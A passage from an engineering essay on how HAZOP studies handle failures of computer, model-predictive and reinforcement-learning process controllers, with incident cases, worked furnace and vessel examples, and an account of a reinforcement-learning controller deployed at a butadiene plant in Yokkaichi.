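Still, Milford Haven is weaker evidence against the record than it first appears, because HSE also blames poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. There were too many alarms for the operators to respond effectively, and the screens gave no overview of the process. If the screens had shown the flows into and out of the vessel side by side, the operators would have had a good chance of noticing that liquid was going in and none was coming out. These failings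 could have caused a serious accident even if the worksheet had described the valve perfectly.

The storm is harder to record in any worksheet because it upset several units together, while a HAZOP row normally starts with one cause and assumes that the rest of the plant is running as intended. The operators faced the jammed valve during the other upsets, with alarms from all of them arriving at once.

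### A valve that obeyed another card's commands

The third case comes from *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995) by John Brazendale of HSE, who reproduces it from HSE's collection of control system incidents. At a chemical plant under computer control, a gas valve on a reactor opened unintentionally. The waste-gas vent line ruptured and released noxious gas. The investigators found that the valve worked correctly and that neither the program nor an operator had opened it.

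They then examined the output cards, the circuit boards that turn the computer's messages into signals for the valves. The cards at this plant shared one set of wires, called a highway. Each message carried an address, a string of ones and zeros, and a card was supposed to act only on messages with its own address. Suppose one card has the address 0101 and another 1101. If a wiring fault stops the first card from reading the leading digit, it will act on messages meant for either card.

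Something very similar had happened. The card that drove the gas valve had two input terminals for one of the digits, and the unused terminal had to be connected to electrical ground during installation, but someone had left that connection out. The card therefore responded to commands meant for a different type of card that switched other equipment on and off.

The designers wanted the gas valve to stay where it was if the air supply failed, so they drove it with a card that sends a train of pulses. This card, chosen for safety, had the extra terminal so that the engineer could choose between positive and negative pulses. The valve later opened because the connection to that terminal was missing.

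A team could have covered the direct effect of this fault with the row "more flow: gas valve opens", and might also have noted from the drawing that the valve stays in position when it loses air. Neither entry would have been wrong. But the valve opened because of the commands the computer was sending to some other equipment, so the failure depended on the state of the rest of the plant. The fault stayed hidden for six years, until a particular combination of plant states came up. A team that works out the consequence of "gas valve opens" with everything else normal may be studying a situation in which this fault would never appear.

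The missing connection affected two gas valves, although Brazendale describes only one as having opened. The case is good evidence that a single kind of wiring error can affect more than one valve. It is only indirect evidence that one faulty card could move many valves at once, which would be worse. That is realistic, since an output card commonly serves eight or more devices. A HAZOP would normally list those devices on separate rows, often in different nodes, and the worksheet seldom shows which of them share a card.

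The six years without a failure also show why counting failures can mislead. An engineer who reviewed the two valves after five years would have found no failures in ten valve-years, even though the defect had been there the whole time.

### What 34 incidents had in common

HSE analysed 34 incidents to identify the phase of each system's life in which the main cause arose. Brazendale gives the share for each phase, from which the number of incidents can be calculated.

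| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44.1% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20.6% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 14.7% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 14.7% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 5.9% | 2 |

A specification is the statement of what the control system must do. Some specifications were inadequate because nobody had analysed the plant's hazards well enough, others because nobody had considered how a critical failure of the control system itself should change the specification. A HAZOP team can leave this second problem unresolved if it records "output frozen" without asking whether the system should behave differently because of that failure.

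Some instruments work as specified but still fail to detect the problem they were installed to detect. *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, gives an example from a water supply that a plant also relied on for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and an alternative supply came into use. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but the closed pipe trapped the pressure inside it, so the alarm stayed silent although no water was available. The pressure sensor was working and its reading was correct. In the three-state record, this signal would count as frozen, but a team looking for faults in the instrument would have found none.

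Brazendale distinguishes random hardware faults, such as those due to wear, from systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification or design that make a system fail under a particular combination of inputs, including what operators type in. The high and low entries suit random faults such as a blocked nozzle. A systematic fault can also send an output high or low, but it can just as easily produce an ordinary value when that value is dangerous. One of Brazendale's examples is a computer that opens a valve at the wrong time.

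He says that the failure modes of computer systems are complex, "very large in number, and not always predictable". He concludes that nobody can test such a system fully, and that engineers have to prevent mistakes through the way they design and maintain it. If he is right, any short list of a computer's failures will be incomplete. The list may still help a team work out consequences, since a valve can only be somewhere between open and shut, whatever the program fault. But the team can't rely on the list to show that they have considered everything the computer might do.

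The shares in the table are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Brazendale says that 34 incidents are too few to be statistically significant. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 61 percent. These incidents weren't chosen at random. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), the later edition of the booklet that published the analysis, says that it uses actual incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects. Incidents chosen for that purpose will lean towards preventable causes. Like the accidents above, they give no failure rate.

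Assigning one primary cause to each incident takes judgement too. HSE classed the miswired card under installation and commissioning. But the inspection before delivery had also failed to find the missing connection, and HSE criticised the designers' decision to let a safety-related system depend on a single digit. Another analyst could reasonably have classed the case under design.

HSE left the analysis unchanged in 2003, judging without a new count that its findings were still valid despite substantial advances in control technology. That judgement is easy to believe for the specification errors, which don't depend on the hardware.

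### When nobody can list the failures

Engineers also responded to unpredictable failures by designing protection that works without a complete list of them. When Brazendale wrote, an international committee was drafting IEC 1508, the main standard for electronic safety systems, later renumbered IEC 61508. The draft divided components into Type A, which have predictable failure modes and good failure data, and Type B, such as microprocessors, which have neither.

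The three-state record implicitly treats the controller as type A. The draft standard had stricter requirements for protection systems built from type B components, and the difference grew with the safety integrity level, which rates how dependable a protection system must be from 1 to 4. At level 2, designers could rely on periodic tests to reveal hidden faults in a type A component. A type B component also needed reasonably good automatic self-tests, unless the system could keep working with one fault present. At level 3, a type B component without very good self-tests had to be part of a system that could keep working with two faults. The committee thus asked designers to make sure that a microprocessor fault would either be detected or do no harm, and didn't try to list every form the fault might take.

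This works only if the backup doesn't share the fault. The usual overflow calculation for the tank multiplies a loop failure rate of 0.1 a year by a one-in-ten chance that the protection fails. Suppose the high-level trip runs on the same computer as LC-1, and a share s of the loop's failures disables the trip as well. Then

overflow frequency = 0.1 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.1)

If s is zero, this gives the familiar 0.01 a year. If a tenth of the failures affect both, it gives 0.019, nearly double. If the computer freezes all its outputs every time it fails, s is close to 1, the trip adds almost no protection, and the loop failures that matter make the tank overflow nearly once in ten years. A worksheet with one row for LC-1 and a trip in the safeguard column looks the same in all three cases.

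Brazendale reports that, under the draft, designers who wanted full credit for two electronic protection systems in parallel had to show, among other things, that the systems were functionally diverse and shared no parts or services whose failure could disable both. Functional diversity generally means measuring a different variable and acting on different equipment. On the tank, a device that weighs the tank and stops the supply pump would probably qualify, but a second level transmitter that closes the same inlet valve wouldn't.

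The draft also barred companies from claiming that an ordinary control system would place a demand on the protection less than once in ten years, unless they had qualified the control system under the standard itself. This limit was close to HSE's. For one tank, such a cap is a sensible substitute for knowing how the controller fails. It is less reassuring where one controller can create several dangerous situations at once, because those situations must still be identified before anyone can design protection against them.

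### Reviewing the computer as well as the pipe

Some companies began to study the control system separately, in what they called a control or computer HAZOP (CHAZOP). The team works from drawings of both the control system and the pipes. There is no single official list of prompts, but the team typically starts by asking what happens if a large part of the system fails: the whole computer, a cabinet, a power supply, a communication link or one input or output card. It then asks what happens if an individual signal goes low, goes high, stops changing, drifts or becomes invalid.

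The questions about signals mostly repeat the three-state record and add drift. The first group of questions is the more important addition. A team that asks "what if this card fails?" has to look up every valve on the card and think about them together, which it would never do by reading the worksheet one pipe at a time. The team would also have had a reason to ask what the batch reactor's computer did on a fault, since "leave everything as it is" was part of the specification. IChemE acknowledged the need for this kind of review when it added the chapter on computer-controlled plants that Crawley mentions to the 2008 edition of its guide.

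Whole-card questions still concern failed equipment. David Pumfrey, then at the University of York, wanted a method that would also examine what the software does. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999), he argues that applying existing methods to computer systems raises significant practical problems. He developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a variant of HAZOP in which the team follows the flow of information through the software instead of the flow of material along a pipe.

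SHARD uses five prompts. "Omission" means that an expected output never comes, and "commission" means that an output comes when none is needed. "Early" and "late" mean that the output comes too soon or too late, and "value" means that it comes on time with the wrong content. This section applies the prompts to the accidents above and to the command that increases the cooling water flow in Kletz's reactor.

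| Prompt | Example | Does the three-state record cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The computer never raises the cooling water | Partly, as "frozen", but without the step in the batch |
| Commission | The gas valve opens on a command meant for another card | Only the valve's movement |
| Early | The computer adds catalyst before the condenser has any water | No |
| Late | The computer raises the water five minutes after the catalyst | No |
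| Value | The computer raises the water to half the necessary flow | Only if the wrong value is at an end of the range |

The two prompts about time are the clearest advance. With the earlier numbers, cooling water that arrives five minutes late lets the reactor warm by 12°C. The output eventually reaches the right value, and it never freezes or stays permanently at the wrong end of its range. Someone who reviewed the final valve positions would find nothing wrong.

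A HAZOP team can ask about timing with the existing method, because the international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, adds "early", "late", "before" and "after" to the seven classic guide words. For the reactor, "catalyst before cooling" would have led the team straight to the dangerous interval. The difficulty is again that teams are not in the habit of using these words.

SHARD also has a limit. A team that applies "omission" to each flow of information in turn will find that the cooling command might not arrive, and separately that some other command might not arrive. It will find the freeze of all outputs only if it also asks what those commands have in common. One of Pumfrey's principles is that an analysis must consider both the software and the machine that runs it, and he designed a companion method, Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis, to examine how they affect each other.

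He evaluated the two methods in a series of large case studies and industrial trials, and revised SHARD's guide words along the way. Most HAZOP variants have less evidence behind them. But he led the evaluation of methods he had designed himself, and a successful trial shows that engineers can use a method to find hazards without showing how many they miss.

Comparing several methods on the same system is more informative. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation funded by electricity companies, compared six methods on digital control systems from nuclear power stations: HAZOP, two forms of FMEA, fault tree analysis, purpose graph analysis, and STPA, which looks for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has written that it was the only method to find the scenario of a real accident at a plant of that design,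 and that the analysts hadn't known about the accident. If so, the result is striking, but it concerns one accident, and Leveson has an interest in STPA's success. The skill of each team could also have affected the outcome as much as its method did.

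## Which assumptions the record makes, and which fail for multivariable learned controllers

A team that writes "LC-1 output high", "low" or "frozen" assumes at least seven things about LC-1, all roughly true of a pneumatic instrument. Five had already failed for predictive controllers, which companies have used since the 1970s to set several outputs together. A sixth, that the controller's rule stays the same between reviews, fails if a learned controller keeps training on the plant. The seventh, that a valve goes to a known position when it loses air or power, holds no matter what computes the output.

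### Controllers that set several outputs together

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) defines model predictive control (MPC) as a class of computer algorithms that use an explicit model of a plant to predict its response. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, the year before Lawley published his worksheet. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says MPC has been standard in various industries since the 1980s, and mentions one vendor with more than 1,000 installations.

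To build the model, engineers move each output on the running plant and record how the measurements respond. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, write that this testing and modelling often takes more than half of a project's time. The finished controller then repeats four steps, typically every 30 seconds to two minutes:

1. Compare the latest measurements with the earlier predictions, and correct future predictions by the difference.
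2. Find the best steady operating point within the plant's limits.
3. Compute a series of moves, for all the outputs together, that brings the plant towards that point.
4. Send only the first move, and start again.

In the third step, the controller typically looks for the moves that make this total as small as possible:

total = sum of (predicted value − target)² + weight × sum of (moves)²

A larger weight gives gentler moves. Companies pay for this kind of control because a unit is often most profitable where several limits meet. Qin and Badgwell explain that better control lets operators run closer to a limit without crossing it, but running closer also leaves less room for a controller's mistakes.

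A learned controller can do the same job with a rule learned from data or by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and adjusts its rule to reduce a running penalty. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes this rule, called a policy, as a mapping from the state of the plant to a whole set of outputs. Like MPC, the policy takes in many measurements and produces many outputs. But an engineer can read an MPC model and see that opening the steam valve should raise the temperature, whereas a neural network policy is a long list of numbers with no individual meaning.

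### The seven assumptions

| What a team assumes | Predictive controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement drives one output | False | False, if it sets several outputs |
| Loops fail separately | False | False, if it sets several outputs |
| Failure means broken hardware | False; the model can be wrong | False; the training can be wrong |
| A failed output rests at a limit or stands still | Often true if the computer stops, but not if the model is wrong | Often true if the computer stops, but not if the rule is wrong |
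| A working controller acts correctly | Only where the model fits the plant | Only where the training fits the plant, which is harder to check |
| The rule stays the same between reviews | Usually true | False if training continues |
| Loss of air or power leads to a known position | True of the valve | True of the valve |

A small example shows how the first two fail. Suppose that a predictive controller has two outputs and two measurements, and that its model is

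change in reading 1 = 2 × change in output 1 + change in output 2

change in reading 2 = change in output 1 + 2 × change in output 2

If the first transmitter starts to read 3 points too high, the controller has to lower reading 1 by 3 and leave reading 2 alone. If we ignore the penalty on moves, the only way to do this is to lower output 1 by 2 points and raise output 2 by 1. One bad transmitter has moved two valves in opposite directions. An engineer who found output 2 too high would have no reason to suspect the first transmitter unless they knew the model.

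A stuck valve can also affect more than one reading. If output 1 can't move and a disturbance raises reading 1 by 2 points, the controller can only adjust output 2. It weights both errors equally, so it lowers output 2 by 0.4 points. Reading 1 is then still 1.6 points high, and reading 2, which was fine before, is 0.8 points low. This behavior is intentional. Seborg writes in *Model Predictive Control* that one aim of MPC is to control as many variables as possible when a sensor or actuator is unavailable.

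Darby and his co-authors also write that when a valve reaches the end of its travel, its own loop loses control and the MPC model becomes wrong for every other variable that depends on that loop. In Control Global's *Model Predictive Control*, Darby adds that the models include the response of the ordinary loops underneath. So a technician who retunes one of those loops, or leaves it in manual, makes the predictive controller's model less accurate without touching the controller itself.

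The outputs also share a computer. According to ABB Review (2014), ABB's MPC had traditionally run on a separate server that exchanged measurements and outputs with the plant's main control system. If that link fails, the control system stops receiving new values for every output sent over it, and all of them may freeze together, as in Kletz's batch reactor.

The assumptions about broken hardware and resting outputs fail when the controller's model is wrong. Qin and Badgwell note that a plant's behaviour changes over time, for instance as its catalyst ages. A controller whose model no longer fits may send ordinary but wrong values, such as 63 percent. Darby and his co-authors warn that engineers can't make up for a poor model by tuning. No hardware needs repair, so the fault would be as hard to find in maintenance records as the programming errors in the French accident files.

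Learned controllers can be wrong in more ways while their outputs stay in the middle of the range. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning and tries it on the controller of a delivery drone. Its list of unsafe actions resembles SHARD's prompts, but adds actions of the right type in the wrong context. The safety checklist for software that uses machine learning in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also includes actions in the wrong sequence and actions that last too long or stop too early. A badly trained controller may also make its outputs oscillate, or move a valve in the wrong direction.

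Whether a working controller acts correctly depends on what its designers specified. An MPC engineer writes the plant's limits directly into the calculation. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning doesn't by itself guarantee stability, or that a variable will settle exactly at its set point. The usual framework for adding limits to reinforcement learning typically enforces them only on average. If a reactor peaks at 90°C in half its runs and 108°C in the other half, the average peak is 99°C, which meets a 100°C limit even though half the runs exceed it.

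*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a good example of a choice that a HAZOP team would want to know about. Its training reward depends on two things, the opening of a valve and the concentration in a reactor, and the weight on both grows during each run:

weight at time t = (exp(5t/T) − 1) / (exp(5) − 1)

where T is the length of the run. A fifth of the way through, the weight is about 0.01. Halfway through it is 0.08, and at the end it is 1. An error early in the run therefore costs about one percent as much as the same error at the end. The weighting is deliberate, since the controller is meant for steady operation, and it gave smoother control than the method it was compared with. But a controller trained this way has had little reason to behave well during start-up, and no piping diagram would show that. HAZOP teams at ICI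 also concentrated on the steady state, so the training and the review could easily neglect the same few hours.

The assumption that a controller follows a fixed rule mostly held for MPC. Engineers rebuild the models, but only when someone decides to, and the company's procedure for managing changes should then apply. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, describe a tendency to require a new study every five years, because plants change. Some learned controllers change much faster. Bloor and colleagues describe a two-stage method in which a policy trains first on an approximate model and then on the real process. If such a controller updated its rule once a day, more than 1,800 versions could run between two five-year reviews. Bloor and colleagues also cite work in which a learned program continuously adjusts the model inside a predictive controller, so MPC also loses its fixed rule when learning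 is added. A policy that stops training before installation keeps a fixed rule, although the plant around it still changes.

The assumption about loss of air or power is the only one that still holds almost entirely, because a valve's spring doesn't depend on what computed the signal. But a multivariable controller that still has power will respond to the first valve's movement by moving whatever other valves it can, and the fail positions on the drawing don't cover that response.

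### Set points or valves

How much of this matters depends on what the learned controller's outputs connect to. In the first arrangement, the controller sends set points to the existing loops, which still move the valves. This is an ordinary cascade, which *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes as a slower outer loop giving a faster inner loop its set point. MPC usually works this way, and so did most of Aiken's early control computers.

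If a learned controller supervises the tank like this, LC-1 still measures the level and moves the inlet valve. If engineers restrict the set point to between 30 and 70 percent, no set point can make the tank overflow as long as LC-1 and its instruments work.

In the second arrangement, the learned controller moves the valve directly, bypassing LC-1, so LC-1 can't correct a wrong output. Darby and his co-authors suggest considering this arrangement for MPC when a valve would otherwise spend more than a quarter of its time fully open or shut, because direct control lets it work closer to the valve's true limit. However, the controller must then deal with disturbances that the ordinary loop used to correct within seconds.

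The same controller can use both arrangements. In their example of two distillation columns, six of the predictive controller's seven outputs are set points, and the seventh goes straight to the valve that controls the second column's pressure. A team therefore has to ask whether each output moves a valve directly, because a single answer for the whole controller would be misleading.

| Event | Learned controller sends set points | Learned controller moves valves |
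|---|---|---|
| Transmitter fails | Its loop moves the wrong way, as before; other set points may change too | Any of the controller's valves may move |
| Valve sticks | Valve stays put; its loop's output usually goes to one end; other set points may change | Valve stays put; other valves may move |
| Plant loses air | Valves go to their fail positions | Valves go to their fail positions |
| Learned controller stops | Loops keep their last set points or switch to a standby scheme | Valves keep their last positions unless standby loops take over |
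| Learned controller computes wrong values | Loops carry out the wrong set points, within any limits | Valves go to the wrong openings |

The first three rows list the failures that HAZOP teams already know. In Anyakora's survey, the transmitter and valve accounted for about nine-tenths of a level loop's faults, and a learned controller does not make either more reliable. The team should keep those entries in both arrangements and add the last two rows.

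The designers need to answer the fourth row. Darby and his co-authors note that modern control systems can switch to a different set of loops when MPC fails or someone turns it off. They also mention that predictive controllers commonly switch themselves off if they can't find a steady balance for a variable such as a level, and that a brief spike in the measurement can cause this. "Controller off" may therefore happen fairly often when nothing is broken, and the standby loops need to be ready for it.

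Other arrangements don't fit either column neatly. The 2026 reactor study trained its policy to choose a valve opening, but then placed the learned function inside an ordinary loop. That loop adjusts the valve until the difference between the actual opening and the learned one is zero:

controlled value = valve opening − opening given by the learned function

The loop can work correctly and still hold the valve in the wrong place, because the learned function determines where zero is. Bloor and colleagues also describe learned programs that tune ordinary controllers. If one of these programs sets a bad gain, the loop can become unstable even if every set point is right.

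### Twelve entries or 255

Suppose a learned controller moves four valves. The three-state record gives each output three entries:

4 × 3 = 12 single failures

If one controller computes all four outputs, though, several can be wrong together. Each output can be normal, high, low or frozen. Four outputs then have 4⁴ combinations, and in one of these everything is normal:

4⁴ − 1 = 255 failed combinations

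| Outputs failed at once | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| One | 12 |
| Two | 54 |
| Three | 108 |
| Four | 81 |

The worksheet lists only the 12 single failures, fewer than 5 percent of the 255 possible combinations. If each takes ten minutes to review, a team needs two hours for the 12 and more than 42 hours for all 255. The seven outputs of the two-column example have 21 single failures and 16,383 combinations, and reviewing all the combinations would take about 2,700 hours.

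Even these numbers leave out every wrong value between the extremes. If the team considered four outputs, each from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, it would have 11⁴, or 14,641, combinations to discuss, even ignoring timing.

There are too many combinations to list, but HAZOP teams have not necessarily been missing thousands of hazards. With four separate loops, they had good reason to ignore the combinations, since independent faults seldom happen in the same week. A shared controller removes that reason. Most of the 255 combinations are probably harmless or no worse than a single failure, but a few may be dangerous even when none of the individual failures in them is dangerous on its own.

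### A furnace with nothing at a limit

A furnace burns gas with slightly more air than it needs. Let the normal air supply be 1.15 times the amount that exactly burns the fuel. If the fuel changes by a fraction f and the air by a fraction a, then

air ratio = 1.15 × (1 + a) / (1 + f)

When the ratio drops below 1, some of the fuel can't burn, and it may ignite later wherever it meets fresh air.

| Change | Air ratio | Enough air? |
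|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | Yes |
| Fuel up 10 percent | 1.05 | Yes |
| Air down 10 percent | 1.04 | Yes |
| Fuel up 10 percent and air down 10 percent | 0.94 | No |

In the last row, neither output is at a limit or frozen. Each change would be safe by itself, but together they leave the furnace with unburnt fuel equal to about 6.5 percent of the normal fuel supply. Fuel alone would have to rise by more than 15 percent to cause a problem, or air alone fall by more than 13 percent. If fuel rises while air falls, about 7 percent each is enough.

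With two separate loops, this would normally take two faults at once, but one bad input is enough when a learned controller sets both flows. If the flue gas oxygen analyser reads too high, a controller trained to save fuel may reasonably cut the air. If the outlet is also a little cold, the controller will raise the fuel as well.

Conventional designers protect against this by linking the two flows, as in the gas-and-air controller that Isaac described in 1960. Skogestad (2023) counts ratio control and selectors, which pass on the higher or lower of two signals, among industry's standard tools. He disputes the view that MPC has made them outdated, and the furnace example supports him. Suppose a selector below the learned controller limits the fuel to what the measured air can burn with 5 percent excess air. When the air drops by 10 percent, the selector limits the fuel to 1.035 / 1.05, or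 about 99 percent of normal, whatever set point the learned controller sends. A learned controller that moves the fuel valve directly bypasses this protection, unless the designers put the selector between the controller and the valve.

### Doesn't "fuel valve fully open" cover it?

An experienced HAZOP leader could reasonably reply to the furnace example that the worksheet already has a row for "fuel valve fully open". If a fully open valve passes 140 percent of the normal fuel, the air ratio drops to 1.15 / 1.4, or 0.82. The unburnt fuel is then 25 percent of the normal supply, nearly four times as much as in the combined case. The team has therefore already considered a worse version of the same accident and asked for protection against it. A valve can't be more than fully open, so the recorded consequence is the same whether a blocked nozzle or a neural network's miscalculation opened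 it.

Relief engineers use the same reasoning, and it is right for many hazards. The team doesn't have to examine the 255 combinations. The method also works when the team knows nothing about how the controller works, so companies should be reluctant to give it up.

The record works only if the danger grows steadily as a valve opens, and if one valve's extreme is worse than any combination. Neither is always true. Methane in air burns only between about 5 and 15 percent, so a half-open gas valve can produce an explosive mixture when a fully open one would produce a mixture too rich to burn. A combination can be worse than one valve's extreme in a vessel with two inlet valves, where each normally passes 50 units and passes 90 when fully open, and the outlet and relief valve together can handle 150. If one valve opens fully, the total is 90 + 50 = 140, which is safe. If both open only far enough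 to pass 80 each, the total is 160, which exceeds the limit, and no single-valve row in the record includes this accident, even in a milder form.

Where the row does cover the worst consequence, an analyst still needs its frequency. Suppose the fuel and air loops are separate, each fails in the dangerous direction 0.1 times a year, and each fault lasts a week. Then both are wrong together

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 7/365 ≈ 0.0004 times a year

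or about once in 2,600 years. If one controller sets both flows, fails 0.1 times a year, and raises the fuel while cutting the air in one failure out of twenty, the figure is 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years. That is 13 times as often, but the 0.1 a year that analysts usually give a failed loop easily covers it. The bounding row survives this test.

It does worse with a systematic fault, such as a rule that is wrong for a particular situation. If the fault appears at every start-up and the furnace starts four times a year, the frequency is 4 a year, forty times the usual figure. The surveys of instrument failures don't help here because they covered conventional instruments.

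The alarms leave a more serious gap. Suppose the furnace has a high-fuel alarm at 12 percent above normal and a low-air alarm at 12 percent below. These settings are sensible for single faults, because the air ratio is still 1.03 when the fuel alarm sounds and 1.01 when the air alarm sounds. A fully open fuel valve sets off the high-fuel alarm immediately. The combined case, with fuel 10 percent high and air 10 percent low, sets off neither alarm, although the furnace is already short of air. The team's safeguard for the worse consequence therefore doesn't respond to the milder one. An alarm on the ratio of the two flows would respond to both.

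Safeguards may also use the same measurements as the controller. On a conventional drawing, the team can trace which transmitter feeds LC-1 and put the high-level alarm on another. A learned controller may take in every measurement on the unit, including the alarm's, because more data often helps in training. A fault in the alarm's transmitter could then move the controller's outputs and stop the alarm from working at the same time. In the furnace, the faulty oxygen analyser that gives the controller a wrong reading also disables a low-oxygen alarm connected to it. The team can't rely on the word "separate" in the safeguard column until someone checks it against a list of the controller's inputs. Keeping the instruments for alarms and trips off that list is probably the simplest fix, even if the controller performs slightly worse without them.

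The bounding defence justifies keeping "fuel valve fully open" as a description of the worst consequence, but it doesn't justify leaving the frequency and safeguard columns unchanged.

### Is the method at fault, or the habit?

Nancy Leveson objects to far more than the three-state record. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that HAZOP and other methods from the same period rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. In an earlier paper, Leveson and Stephanopoulos wrote that the prevailing assumption was that accidents come from chains of directly related failure events. If that were true, an engineer could work backwards from the accident to the part that failed.

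In her view, software doesn't fit this chain because it doesn't fail unless the computer running it does. It does what its developers intended, and the result is unsafe because they misunderstood the plant or never considered a state the plant could enter. A search for failed components will miss an accident in which every component worked.

Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene after a maintenance stop, and an unforeseen reaction with the catalyst produced gas. When the liquid level in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the valve to the flare to keep liquid out, as designed. This also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. A HAZOP worksheet could not have listed an instrument failure as the cause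 of the closed valve, because no instrument had failed.

Leveson also describes a comparison that Jamal and colleagues made in 2022 on a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the design before start-up and produced 436 actions, but missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another unit tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire found the problem with less than half the people and time. According to the comparison, the HAZOP had also paid too little attention to interactions between controllers, conflicting commands, and common causes that defeat supposedly independent protection. All of these would matter more with a multivariable learned controller.

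The result is impressive, but the test wasn't quite fair, because HAZOP had already missed the cause of this fire. STPA could only do as well or better on that question, which was the most important one. A fair trial would also include plants where HAZOP had found the problem in time. Leveson, who developed STPA, says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. She also predicts that artificial intelligence will make matters worse, but she does so in one sentence of a passage about operators and gives no evidence.

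Others in industry agree with her. A contributor to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, thinks that a typical HAZOP would not have prevented the 1984 Bhopal disaster and that STPA would have. This is hard to assess, because a better study would have helped only if the company had acted on it, and by Leveson's account poor maintenance, flawed design and economic pressure had undermined Bhopal's many safeguards.

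HAZOP's defenders can answer that Leveson is criticising how teams usually apply the method. She concedes that HAZOP looks at deviations as well as failures, which sets it apart from methods such as fault tree analysis. Mocellin (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, leaves the causes to the team's discussion. The procedure doesn't require the cause to be a broken part or limit a controller to three entries. For the furnace, the team need only choose "air ratio" as its parameter, and "less air ratio" then leads immediately to more fuel, less air, or some of each. "More total inflow" works the same way for the vessel with two inlets.

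This answer seems right about the method itself but is less convincing as a description of what teams do. The fertilizer team had leaders with decades of experience and had its results independently reviewed, yet it missed interactions that the guide words would have allowed it to find. Pasman and Rogers accept that even a costly HAZOP can't guarantee that a team has considered every possibility. They also recall Kletz's warning about computer programs that automate HAZOP, which was that some serious hazards don't appear on the drawing and come up only because someone in the room knows about them. The drawing also doesn't show what a learned controller trained on, which measurements it takes in or whether it is still learning, so the person who trained it needs to be in the room.

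## How learned controllers behave and fail: evidence from plants, simulations and hazard studies

Learned controllers have been moving valves in working chemical plants since at least January 2022. The companies that build and use them report steady operation and large energy savings. Their detailed accounts describe no failures, so a HAZOP team can't use them to learn how such a controller goes wrong. Deliberate tests and hazard studies are more useful for that, although two of the most relevant concern a delivery drone and an underwater vehicle.

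### Two valves at Yokkaichi

One of these controllers runs a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, which purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the project began in 2020, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat, and as little steam, as possible. Rain or snow could disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature, and the plant's automatic controllers couldn't handle the disturbance.

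Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, proposed giving both valves to FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning program it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) describes the preparation. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the program learned its rule in it by trial and error. They compared the rule with past operating records to see what it would have done when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its choices. If they couldn't easily explain its behaviour, they went back to training.

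Checking the rule against past problems is the closest any of this comes to a hazard study, but the records cover only the commands the column actually received. Suppose an operator once cut the steam by 10 points and the level recovered. If the program would have cut it by only 4 points, nobody can tell from the records whether the level would still have recovered.

For the next six months, the program only proposed valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. A list of the proposals they refused would be useful to a HAZOP team, since an expert thought each of those outputs was wrong. Control Global does not report how many there were.

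The program then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No one took over manually, and no product fell outside its specification. At their old pace, the operators would have made 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time.

No ordinary loop sat between the program and the valves to correct a wrong output. The plant relied instead on rule-based limits, its existing alarms and interlocks (devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold), and the operators' ability to switch the program off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

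If limits of this kind keep each valve between 20 and 80 percent open, the program can no longer drive a valve fully open or fully closed. The failures that remain are mostly wrong values in between, which the three-state record leaves out. Separate limits on each valve also don't prevent a harmful combination of two permitted openings, as in the furnace example.

### When to switch it off

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking if they could stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. The staff add that a person can't operate both valves at once, and that the AI sometimes makes moves no human would think of.

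By the companies' account nothing went wrong, so the outputs only looked faulty. The phone calls are still a warning about relying on operators as a safeguard. A valve driven fully open is easy to recognise as a possible fault, but an unusual pair of partial openings could be a clever move or a mistake, and the operator may have to wait for the level to change to find out which. The operators now feel comfortable with the program, which should mean fewer false alarms but could also make them slower to step in when the program is wrong.

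The staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if things go wrong. But staff normally adjusted these two valves by hand, because the automatic controllers had failed at the job. So the fallback is presumably a person adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, and both valves probably stay where they are until that person acts. A HAZOP team could fairly record this as "both outputs frozen".

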